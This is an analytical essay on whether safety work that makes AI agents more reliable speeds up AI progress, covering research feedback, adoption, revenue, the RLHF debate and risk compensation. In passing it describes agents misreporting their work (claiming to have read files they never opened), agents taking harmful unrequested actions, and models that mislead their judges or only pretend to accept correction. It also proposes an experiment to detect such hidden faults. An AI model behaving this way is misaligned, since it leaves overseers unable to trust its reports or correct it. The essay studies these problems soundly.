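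A different choice of input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts every stage of development. Using that figure instead of the threefold one, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the engineers' estimate would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they expect research to be growing more responsive to better models.

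Reliability affects the middle factor. If two models have the same benchmark score, the one that needs less supervision will add more to research. Work on reliability could therefore strengthen the loop without showing up in the index, which supports the critics' argument.

How much this matters depends on whether the loop is above the threshold. Below it, a lasting improvement in research effort has a limited effect. Suppose dependable agents raise research effort by 10%, a little less than the gain from moving from 80% to 95% success in the worked example. The return to research is about 1, so algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient than they would have been. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows about 4.5-fold, a 10% lead equals 13 days of progress. If the improved models also contribute to research, at 9% per point, the lead grows to about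 a month. Above the threshold, the lead would keep growing, and the same gain in reliability could bring powerful AI much closer.

Progress can also speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them uses by 90%. Total use falls by 45%, but further work on that process can save only another 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as it does when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as with new model architectures. They think a rapid acceleration in narrow, checkable skills is more likely in the near term than one that reaches the wider economy.

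Other analysts think the loop could become stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their claim concerns a later stage than the partly automated research of 2026, so the 9% figure doesn't refute it. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, find none overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

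Forecasters also disagree. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Reliability requirements in forecasts

Some forecasts of when AI will take over research depend directly on reliability. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends on the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can take over a laboratory's research engineering. One method the project uses to estimate when this will happen is to extend METR's 80% time horizon to the length of task such a system would have to manage. In later forecasts, the group calls a similar milestone the "automated coder".

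The date then depends on the task length and success rate the forecaster requires. Suppose the leading agents have an 80% horizon of 2 hours that doubles every four months. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, it is about ten doublings, or 40 months, away. If a working month is enough, the wait is about 26 months. If the coder has to complete year-long tasks with 99% success, the wait rises from 40 months to about 58, assuming a constant chance of failure throughout each task.

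In a forecast of this kind, a reliability improvement that doubles the 80% horizon makes the automated coder arrive four months earlier, if the trend continues from the higher level. The trend already includes companies' routine reliability work, so only work beyond that counts. The forecast also relies on METR's tasks, which are easier to score than most work inside a laboratory, so an agent could reach the required horizon on them and still need close supervision in a real project. A forecaster can allow for this by requiring a longer horizon, but nobody knows how much longer it should be.

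An automated coder would still lack the judgement to choose research questions. If unassisted researchers would need five years to close that gap, and automated coders made research 1.74 times as fast, closing it would take just under three years. In the worked example, research can at most double in speed while people still do half of it, so closing the gap would take at least two and a half years. Forecasts that the gap will close much faster depend on people delegating far more than half of research.

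### Reliability, ideas or computing power

To the person supervising agents, unreliability looks like the main obstacle to faster research. Anthropic's staff can't read what their agents produce, and OpenAI's researchers still have to step in on most successful tasks that take a few hours. Two of the most active people in the training contest told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, The Decoder reports. An agent could take over much of that labour without having better ideas than people do, as long as it ran each attempt properly and reported failures truthfully. If it misreports the results, it can lead people to drop a good idea or pursue a bad one.

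Reliability also affects how much research people can delegate. At 80% success, delegating three-quarters of the work instead of half increases the overall speed-up from 1.54 to 2.1, a bigger gain than raising success to 95% on the original half. People keep some tasks because checking an agent's work would take as long as doing it themselves. They could delegate many of these tasks to an agent whose results needed only an occasional check.

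The two rejected papers suggest that ideas are the obstacle, since agents did all of the engineering but failed at the research. In OpenAI's analysis of how its researchers use coding agents, high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of agent output even as every kind of research activity grew. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. But AI judgement may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If that continues, research will be limited less by a lack of good ideas and more by whether people can trust agents to carry them out.

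Computing power could limit research however good the agents are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If laboratories already have more good experiments than chips to run them on, agents that propose and code more experiments will add little.

A natural experiment at OpenAI supports this. According to OpenAI, new security rules in August 2026 cut the computing power allocated to one class of reinforcement-learning experiments by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power had gone to other models within that week. Researchers evidently had other uses for it, although the figures don't show how valuable those were. A dependable agent would still help somewhat, because a badly run experiment wastes computing power as well as time.

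A lack of data may also limit the speedup. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI system can't become good at most things without practice, and that companies lack the data for it to practise on. Automated researchers could not easily produce that data, partly because they couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand. Developers trying to make agents more reliable face the same difficulty, since dependable behaviour is hardest to train on tasks that nobody can score.

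On this evidence, unreliable agents hold back research most on tasks between these extremes, which people can specify clearly but can't easily check. Computing power is more likely to limit engineering that programs can score, and judgement is more likely to limit the choice of what to study. Better reliability alone would therefore probably speed up research by tens of per cent under 2026 conditions. The estimate would have to rise if agents became dependable enough to work without review, or if their judgement caught up with their engineering skills.

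Laboratories could test how much their progress depends on research labour and on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress, perhaps with AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers would add little without more computing power, more dependable agents would add little too.

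## How dependable agents attract customers and investment

Computing power limits some AI research however good the agents are, and companies need money to buy it. Making agents more reliable could bring in some of that money. Customers can give an agent more work if it fails less often, so they pay more for it. The company selling the agent can then rent more computing power or make a case to investors for funding it, and its rivals have a reason to spend more too.

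### What a failure costs the customer

Suppose an agent saves a company $50 whenever it does a task properly, and a failure costs the company D dollars. The agent is worth using if its failure rate is below:

50 / (50 + D)

If a failure costs only $20, because an employee sees at once that the result is useless, the agent pays for itself even when it fails 70% of the time. If a failure costs $450, the agent pays for itself only if it fails less than 10% of the time, and if a failure costs $4,950, only if it fails less than 1% of the time.

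As failure rates fall, agents become worth using on tasks where mistakes do more damage. Companies can also limit the damage instead of waiting for better agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents to work and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Reliability was the main difficulty. Asked for their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, a category that also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

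These teams had deployed their agents anyway, by limiting what the agents could do on their own. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system, and others made their changes in an isolated copy, where rule-based checks vetted them. Even so, teams whose agents took minutes to respond said the agents were about ten times faster than people.

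For these teams, unreliability limited how much an agent could do by itself. It's harder to tell how often unreliability kept companies from using agents at all, because the researchers studied teams with working systems and found many of them through their own professional contacts.

### Whether unreliability holds adoption back

Business leaders name several barriers to adopting AI agents about equally often. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders of US companies between April and June 2026, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Only 15% had agents working together at scale, and the rest were still testing or expanding. The leaders cited a lack of unified, accessible data (72%), an inability to trust and govern agents (70%), and the cost and complexity of connecting agents to existing systems (67%).

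These answers overlap. Since 72% named data, at most 28% can have named trust but not data. Most of the companies that didn't trust their agents would therefore still have had a data problem even if the agents had been trustworthy. Reducing errors also leaves some governance questions open, such as which files an agent may open and who is responsible for what it does.

A November 2026 study of large US companies by the business publisher PYMNTS found the same split between using agents and trusting them. While 89% of the companies used agents, only 20% would let them complete tasks, even with approval. Another 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Among executives, 51% said internal barriers held AI back more than the technology did.

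Trust can also fall quickly. In July 2026, 75% of companies running autonomous agents told VentureBeat that they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56% by August. The two surveys may differ by chance, but agents are unlikely to have become much worse in a month, so customers' confidence probably depends on more than the error rate. The companies kept buying tools to evaluate their agents.

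Confidence is fragile partly because companies often can't measure how reliable an agent is. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had no formal set of test tasks. Mistakes by an AI agent used in insurance, for example, came to light only when money went missing or a patient's approval arrived late. Specialists have this difficulty too. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, mostly at large technology companies, lists unreliable evaluation signals among six main challenges, along with instability when the underlying model changes. If an agent became more dependable without its users finding out, they would have no reason to trust it with more.

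The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that even leading agents are unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts. Asianet Newsable's *Agentic AI Tools See Productivity Fall in 30% of Firms* reports that McKinsey found productivity fell in nearly 30% of companies after teams began using agentic tools. The article also reports that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% trusted it. But McKinsey blamed the drop in productivity on companies adopting the tools without a systematic approach, a problem that better agents would only partly fix.

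Unreliability therefore looks like one of several obstacles to companies adopting agents, and the main obstacle to letting agents work unsupervised once adopted. More reliable agents would mostly raise spending among existing customers. They would do little for companies held back by data and integration problems until those were fixed.

### Revenue grew anyway

Rabanser and colleagues found only slight gains in reliability over roughly the two years to mid-2026. The market for agents grew rapidly over the same period. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

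Much of the growth came from agents. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls the coding agent Claude Code the biggest driver and says customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps. Programmers were a good first market because an agent's failures usually do them little harm. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that coding is one of the rare kinds of work with quick, automatic checks, so D in the formula is small.

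Sales figures suggest that customers were mainly paying for more capable models. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that models less than six months old generated more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. Nearly 12,000 customers were spending more than $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Many have no long-term contract and can leave when a competitor's model improves. Newer models also differ in price, speed and reliability, so the figures can't isolate what customers were paying for, but they show that customers didn't wait for dependable agents before spending heavily. Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less*, reports on a November 2026 survey in which companies were still spending heavily while lacking trust in some areas of the technology.

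Fewer failures could reduce what customers pay per finished task. Usage-based billing accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so customers generally pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent succeeds half the time and a customer reruns it until it works, each finished task takes two attempts on average. At 90% success it takes 1.1. The customer's bill per finished task falls by 44%, so Anthropic's revenue rises only if customers order more than 1.8 times as many tasks. They may well do so, given how much work they withhold from agents.

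### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers, according to Grandhi. That leaves $6.5 billion for research, training and other uses, or about 40 cents of every dollar of revenue. If that proportion held, an extra $1 billion in sales would pay for about $400 million of computing power for those uses.

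But revenue did not limit this spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing power and earned $4.6 billion, so investors paid the difference. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Those figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's prospectus. On November 10, Anthropic set a price range for its shares that would bring it $84.6 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about two and a half times what its customers paid in the first nine months of the year.

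Sales therefore affect computing power mainly by shaping what investors and suppliers expect. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due by September 2027. A reliability improvement made now would hardly change that sum, because the contracts already exist, but it would affect how much the company is willing to commit to next.

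McKinsey counted $61 billion of equity investment in companies that make agentic software tools in the first half of 2026, against about $5 billion in all of 2025. But $60 billion of that came from the acquisition of Cursor, a code-editor company. Payment for an acquisition goes largely to the previous owners, so the deal doesn't add $60 billion to AI research.

More money for one company does not always mean more total computing power, either. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing power with some of the world's largest technology companies, many of which have far greater resources. It also told them that most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan and that efforts to build capacity elsewhere are at an early stage. While chips are scarce, a company with higher sales may outbid a rival for them. Overall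 AI progress speeds up only if the extra demand leads to more chip factories, power plants and data centres, which take years to build, or if the chips go to a company that uses them better.

Competition increases the effect of extra sales. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning more in three months than in all of the previous year. Then its quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, and Mowshowitz thinks that rivals' models had become more attractive in practice. Companies in this position are under pressure to keep competitors' agents from pulling ahead. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, money earned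 from dependable agents would help fund the feedback loop that critics fear most.

### The precedent of RLHF

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought people would need a working basic method before they could fix its deeper faults. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended the work against the criticism that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

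He argued that other people were going to develop RLHF anyway, and that this was more certain the more commercially important it became. He thought it mattered little to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and adding more people at the same time brings diminishing returns. He allowed that particular cases could be exceptions. He also denied that RLHF hides problems, and said that holding it back would have created an overhang.

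Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had probably made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top 10. He thought it might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. He saw it as nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because companies couldn't stop them from saying offensive or controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control. In the meantime, Anthropic was the only other company focused on advancing AI that had built its own RLHF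 system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka asked why, if others were about to do the same work, they hadn't already done it.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He assumed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year and typically varied by about half from year to year. If new products and the excitement about them caused half of that variation, they accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to have caused only 8% to 20% of that amount, which didn't seem like much for the most successful AI product so far.

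Christiano answered that attributions of this kind add up to many times the year's investment. One could also credit billions of dollars to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, better chips and each earlier model, since each arguably had at least as large an effect.

Christiano later softened the objection, because the effects of independent causes don't simply add up. Some raise investment and others lower it, so they partly cancel out. The squares of their typical effects add up instead. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² equals 100². Christiano also realised that Habryka was using a much broader definition of AI investment than he had assumed, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that definition.

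By then, Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano thought that if OpenAI hadn't released it, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka guessed that each dollar ChatGPT attracted sped up powerful AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. He also worried about the number of companies in that race, because governments would find AI harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft were both competing hard.

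RLHF explains only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks or more. Christiano attributed most of it to a free, convenient chat window and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since 2020.

### What later events can settle

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, is a single case and shows little about how well imitation could have worked in place of RLHF. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it commercially unviable, and an outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a much worse product. But another participant suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

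A direct experiment would be a better test of Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. A laboratory could train one copy of a model by imitation and another by RLHF, offer both through the same chat interface, and compare how long people keep using them and how often their answers embarrass the company. This wouldn't show when a rival would have thought of RLHF.

The industry's growth does little to settle the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so Christiano could be right that RLHF mattered little commercially then, even if it mattered a great deal later. Both would also expect huge investment, Habryka because he thinks ChatGPT started a race, and Christiano because he thinks people were bound to notice how good the models were, at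 the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

Other companies' later use of RLHF doesn't show that they would have developed it independently, either, because they had seen ChatGPT succeed. Nobody can rerun 2022 without ChatGPT, so any estimate of the delay will depend on a judgement about how quickly another company would have developed something similar.

### Where agent reliability differs

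Reliability work resembles RLHF in that both make more of a model's existing ability useful to customers. But few people wanted to do RLHF when Christiano began, and most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. By 2026, though, every company selling agents had a reason to make them dependable. The first risk Anthropic describes to investors is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including taking harmful, unrequested actions. It also warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

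Christiano's argument that others would have done the work is therefore stronger for agent reliability than it was for RLHF. But this also makes it more likely that others would have produced the safety benefits, a problem Habryka noticed with the argument about RLHF. He recalled that some defenders had said both that their work was important because nobody else would do it and that it was harmless because everybody would. Christiano replied that doing the work before it was commercially important let researchers start sooner on the problems that came next. That defence is harder to apply to agents because customers already want them to be reliable, unless a project concerns failures that customers don't notice.

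The Christiano–Habryka figures give a rough idea of how much the commercial route adds to A, the number of days by which reliability work brings powerful AI closer. Suppose a safety team makes Anthropic's agents more dependable two months sooner than the company otherwise would have, and customers spend 5% more during those months. At $81 billion a year, the extra revenue is about $675 million. If 40% of it pays for computing power for research and training, that is $270 million, or one thirty-seventh of the $10 billion that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. Dividing their estimates by 37 gives 5 to 18 hours for Christiano and one and a half to three days for Habryka.

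If the team published its method and OpenAI's sales rose too, the effect would be about 1.6 times as large, using PYMNTS's October estimate that OpenAI's revenue was running near $50 billion a year. Investors might also respond to faster growth by investing far more than the growth itself brings in. But AI companies spend much more than they did in 2023, so each extra dollar matters less, and some of the money would only bid up the price of scarce chips. The assumed two-month lead is the most doubtful input. A team a year ahead of the companies would have six times the effect, and a team a week ahead would have almost none.

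RLHF could affect the pace of AI mainly through money and attention, whereas dependable agents can also affect it directly by doing AI research. For an ordinary improvement, this direct effect is probably the larger one. In the earlier example, a lasting 10% gain in research effort was worth between 13 days and a month, though few single projects would produce a gain that large.

The commercial estimate is also based on the assumption that demand grows smoothly, but demand for ChatGPT did not. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within two months, because the public suddenly discovered an ability that had been building up for years. Most large companies already use agents, so a similar surprise is unlikely. But they still withhold most of the work that agents might do, and many can't tell how reliable their agents are. A trusted independent test could persuade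 many of them at once to let agents act alone, even if the agents had not improved. Safety researchers who build such tests could therefore speed up deployment more than engineers who remove a few more errors, although the tests would also show customers which agents still need supervision.

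## How fixing visible failures can remove a reason to wait

Visible failures lead customers to hold agents back. They can also lead a company to delay a model that ignores its instructions, or a government to restrict one after an accident. When researchers fix the failure, they remove the reason for delay. Critics of reliability work count this as a harm, even when the work brings in no money and doesn't speed up research.

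### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, set out the argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
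2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. If the illegible problems could cause a catastrophe, work on highly legible ones has little value and may do harm, much as capabilities research does.

Dai's examples of legible problems, such as a chatbot's willingness to help people build bioweapons, already stop companies from releasing a chatbot. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, because people who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it when someone names it. But in replies to readers he pointed to unsolved questions in philosophy, including moral ones. He also suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions on legible problems alone.

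It is easy to see that an agent has failed when it deletes a customer's database, but harder to tell whether an agent far more capable than its supervisors would still do what they want, partly because nobody has such an agent to test.

Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. But once the problem is legible, working on it directly can be harmful if other problems stay illegible. He wants organisations to notice when this happens and change direction.

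Suppose a project would solve a problem 30 days sooner than anyone else and add 10 days' worth of other preparation. While leaders can't see the problem, the project doesn't affect deployment and is worth at least those 10 days. Suppose that once they can see it, there is a 50% chance that it is the last problem holding deployment back. The project then brings deployment 15 days closer on average. If each day of earlier deployment means one less day of safety research, the project does 5 days' worth of net harm. If the chance is only 20%, deployment comes 6 days closer and the project does 4 days' worth of net good. The project breaks even at a chance of one in three.

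The chance that fixing one failure brings a model's release forward depends on what else is wrong with the model. If it also fails its cybersecurity tests, teaching it to report unfinished work honestly won't get it released sooner. As developers solve more of the visible problems, each remaining one is more likely to be the last one delaying release.

### Whether leaders wait

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait at all. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another thought competitive pressure would make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem. A third said software companies have rushed releases ever since they moved from CDs to servers, because they can fix the product later.

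If these readers are right, fixing visible problems does little to speed up deployment, because the problems weren't delaying it. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems are likely to hold deployment back. That makes the argument harder to use, since a researcher has to find out which failures would stop a release.

Dai's argument may apply better to agent reliability than to much other safety work, because unreliable agents hurt paying customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on other people, or that is delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated intimate images, which harm the victims rather than the company. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. But a customer whose database disappears knows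 which product to blame and can cancel the contract.

This argument applies less well to misreporting. When an agent claims to have read files it never opened, researchers know about the problem, but the customer usually sees only a confident report and may never notice, so fixing it might not remove any reason to wait. One reader pointed out that a problem can be clear to some people and not to others. Another suggested that many researchers who work on current models believe executives and policymakers still can't see those models' problems.

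Some problems are only partly understood, and solving one can be a good way to make other people understand it. Research on a visible problem also doesn't always remove the reason for caution. A reader gave the example of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. If researchers keep building defences and attackers keep defeating them, the research strengthens the case for waiting.

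Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Another reader thought that without Carlsmith, Anthropic's specification of how its models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. Few people would expect a company to delay a model because that specification was mediocre.

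The same reader argued that the best time to work on a catastrophic risk may be just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then build examples of the problem and run experiments on it. Dai acknowledged in a footnote that Christiano had defended RLHF in a similar way, but he questioned whether aligning current models leads as directly to supervising much stronger ones as Christiano supposed. He would also ask Christiano whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

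Some readers thought the hidden problems could wait. If a powerful AI system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, they could deploy it and settle the philosophical questions later with its help. That would make a shorter wait much less harmful, although someone would still have to decide who gets to correct the system, and how. Dai's argument is strongest for hidden problems that people can't fix after deployment, such as a system that only pretends to accept correction.

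Finally, one reader distrusted any argument that a clear improvement does harm because other people will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reply is fair, but it still matters how strongly people respond. If they release a much better system only slightly earlier, the improvement may outweigh the lost time.

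### Whether RLHF covers up problems

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, worried less about leaders' confidence than about the fixes themselves. He thought the ways people make progress on legible problems often make illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF.

An old criticism of RLHF is that it can leave in place bad behaviour that looks fine to the people judging a model, while removing the symptoms that would have made someone investigate. People might then feel safe without having fixed the underlying fault.

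Christiano's first reply was that researchers can still study the faults by training models without RLHF, or by training a model with weak judges and having stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce, since it creates the situation that worries people most, in which a model learns to mislead its judges.

His second reply was that withholding RLHF wouldn't force anyone to find a deeper solution, since companies would use cruder fixes or adopt RLHF later. He thought the critics were unreasonably optimistic about how much superficial problems push people towards deep fixes.

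The second reply applies well to agents. Companies have already deployed unreliable agents by limiting what the agents can do, without fixing the underlying problems. The first reply works for a researcher who can train a second model, but not for a customer, regulator or outside evaluator who sees only the finished model.

Researchers can test whether a particular fix hides a fault. A laboratory could train two copies of an agent, penalising only one for false reports, and give both the file-review task on which agents often claimed a complete review. Researchers could then compare each copy's report with the record of files it opened. If the penalised copy opens more files than the other, or admits which ones it skipped, the training has fixed the fault. If it opens no more files and only words its reports more vaguely, the training has made the fault harder to detect.

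The penalty in this test must not depend on the record used to check the result. An agent trained against that record could learn to open one line of every file and pass the check without reviewing the files.

### When safer systems invite more risk

Leaders can also respond badly to a fix they fully understand. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as a driver might go faster with a seatbelt on. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this effect in a competition between AI developers. In its model, a company that accepts more risk can build a stronger system, and a safety breakthrough lets it build an equally strong system with less risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may instead use the breakthrough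 to build stronger systems, until the whole safety gain is gone.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Two companies compete for a prize, and each chooses r, the probability that its system causes a disaster if it wins. The strength of its system is proportional to r. Its chance of winning is its own system's strength divided by the two systems' combined strength, and it collects the prize only if it wins without a disaster. Against a rival that chooses s, a company can expect this share of the prize:

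r / (r + s) × (1 − r)

When both companies choose a one-in-three risk of disaster, neither can gain by changing its choice. Now suppose a breakthrough doubles the strength each company can get at any level of risk. The formula doesn't change, because both systems are now twice as strong, so the companies still run a one-in-three risk.

The result changes if there is a limit to how strong a system anyone can build. Suppose the limit is 50 points, and before the breakthrough each percentage point of risk added one point of strength. The companies start at 33 points, with a 33% risk. After the breakthrough they would like to reach 67, but they have to stop at 50, where the risk is now only 25%.

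If a disaster instead costs the company responsible as much as the prize is worth, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − 2r), and both companies choose a risk of one-sixth. The same breakthrough raises the strength of their systems from 17 points to 33, still below the maximum, and their risk doesn't fall.

Risk can even rise if a company's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead. For example, that chance might be 50% plus 0.6 percentage points for each point by which the company's system is stronger. Each point of risk would then give a company a larger lead after the breakthrough than before, so both companies would take more risk.

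| Strength gained per point of risk | Risk if companies lose only the prize | Risk if a disaster also costs them the prize's value | Risk if the size of the lead decides, and companies lose only the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In the last row, every company has reached the maximum strength, and further safety improvements reduce risk in all three cases. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern, in which small safety gains may do nothing and large ones help. They conclude, oddly, that safety research may do most good when companies are careless, since such companies are already building the strongest systems they can. They think total risk is highly unlikely to rise in practice, because that requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

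Their model doesn't allow for a safety improvement that raises the maximum. Reliability work probably raises it, since an agent that recovers from its own errors can finish tasks it couldn't finish before. That leaves more room for risk compensation than the table suggests.

In other models, the outcome depends on who bears the cost of failure. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one provider sells access to an AI model to companies that bear the losses from its errors. Those companies want a safer model, so the provider can charge more for one, and competition among the companies generally raises spending on safety. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, which include most agent failures. It gives little reassurance about disasters whose victims aren't customers.

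Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason why better agents could make a company more careful. A reasonable developer in a hurry gives up some usefulness for safety, and if each gain in usefulness matters less than the last, it can give up more when its systems are more capable. A company whose agents save each employee an hour a day may refuse a safety check that takes back half an hour of it, but accept the same check if the agents save six hours.

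Competition can undo this effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Endless racing is possible only if the risk is low, so a fix that lowered the shared risk could end a period of restraint. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace.

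The effect of a safety measure also depends on where it applies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can reduce safety if they cover only the companies that adapt a general model for particular uses, while stronger and better-placed rules can improve both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster.

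The companies in the contest above know how much risk they are taking. Dai's argument requires only that they misjudge the risk, not that they be reckless. Suppose leaders release a model once the risk of disaster they can see falls below 10%. Today the visible risk is 20% and the hidden risk is 15%, so they wait. A fix then cuts the visible risk to 5%, and they release the model with a total risk of 19%. If the fix had come a year later, after research had cut the hidden risk to 8%, the total would have been 13%. If nobody had worked on the hidden risk during that year, the delay would not have lowered the total.

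### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

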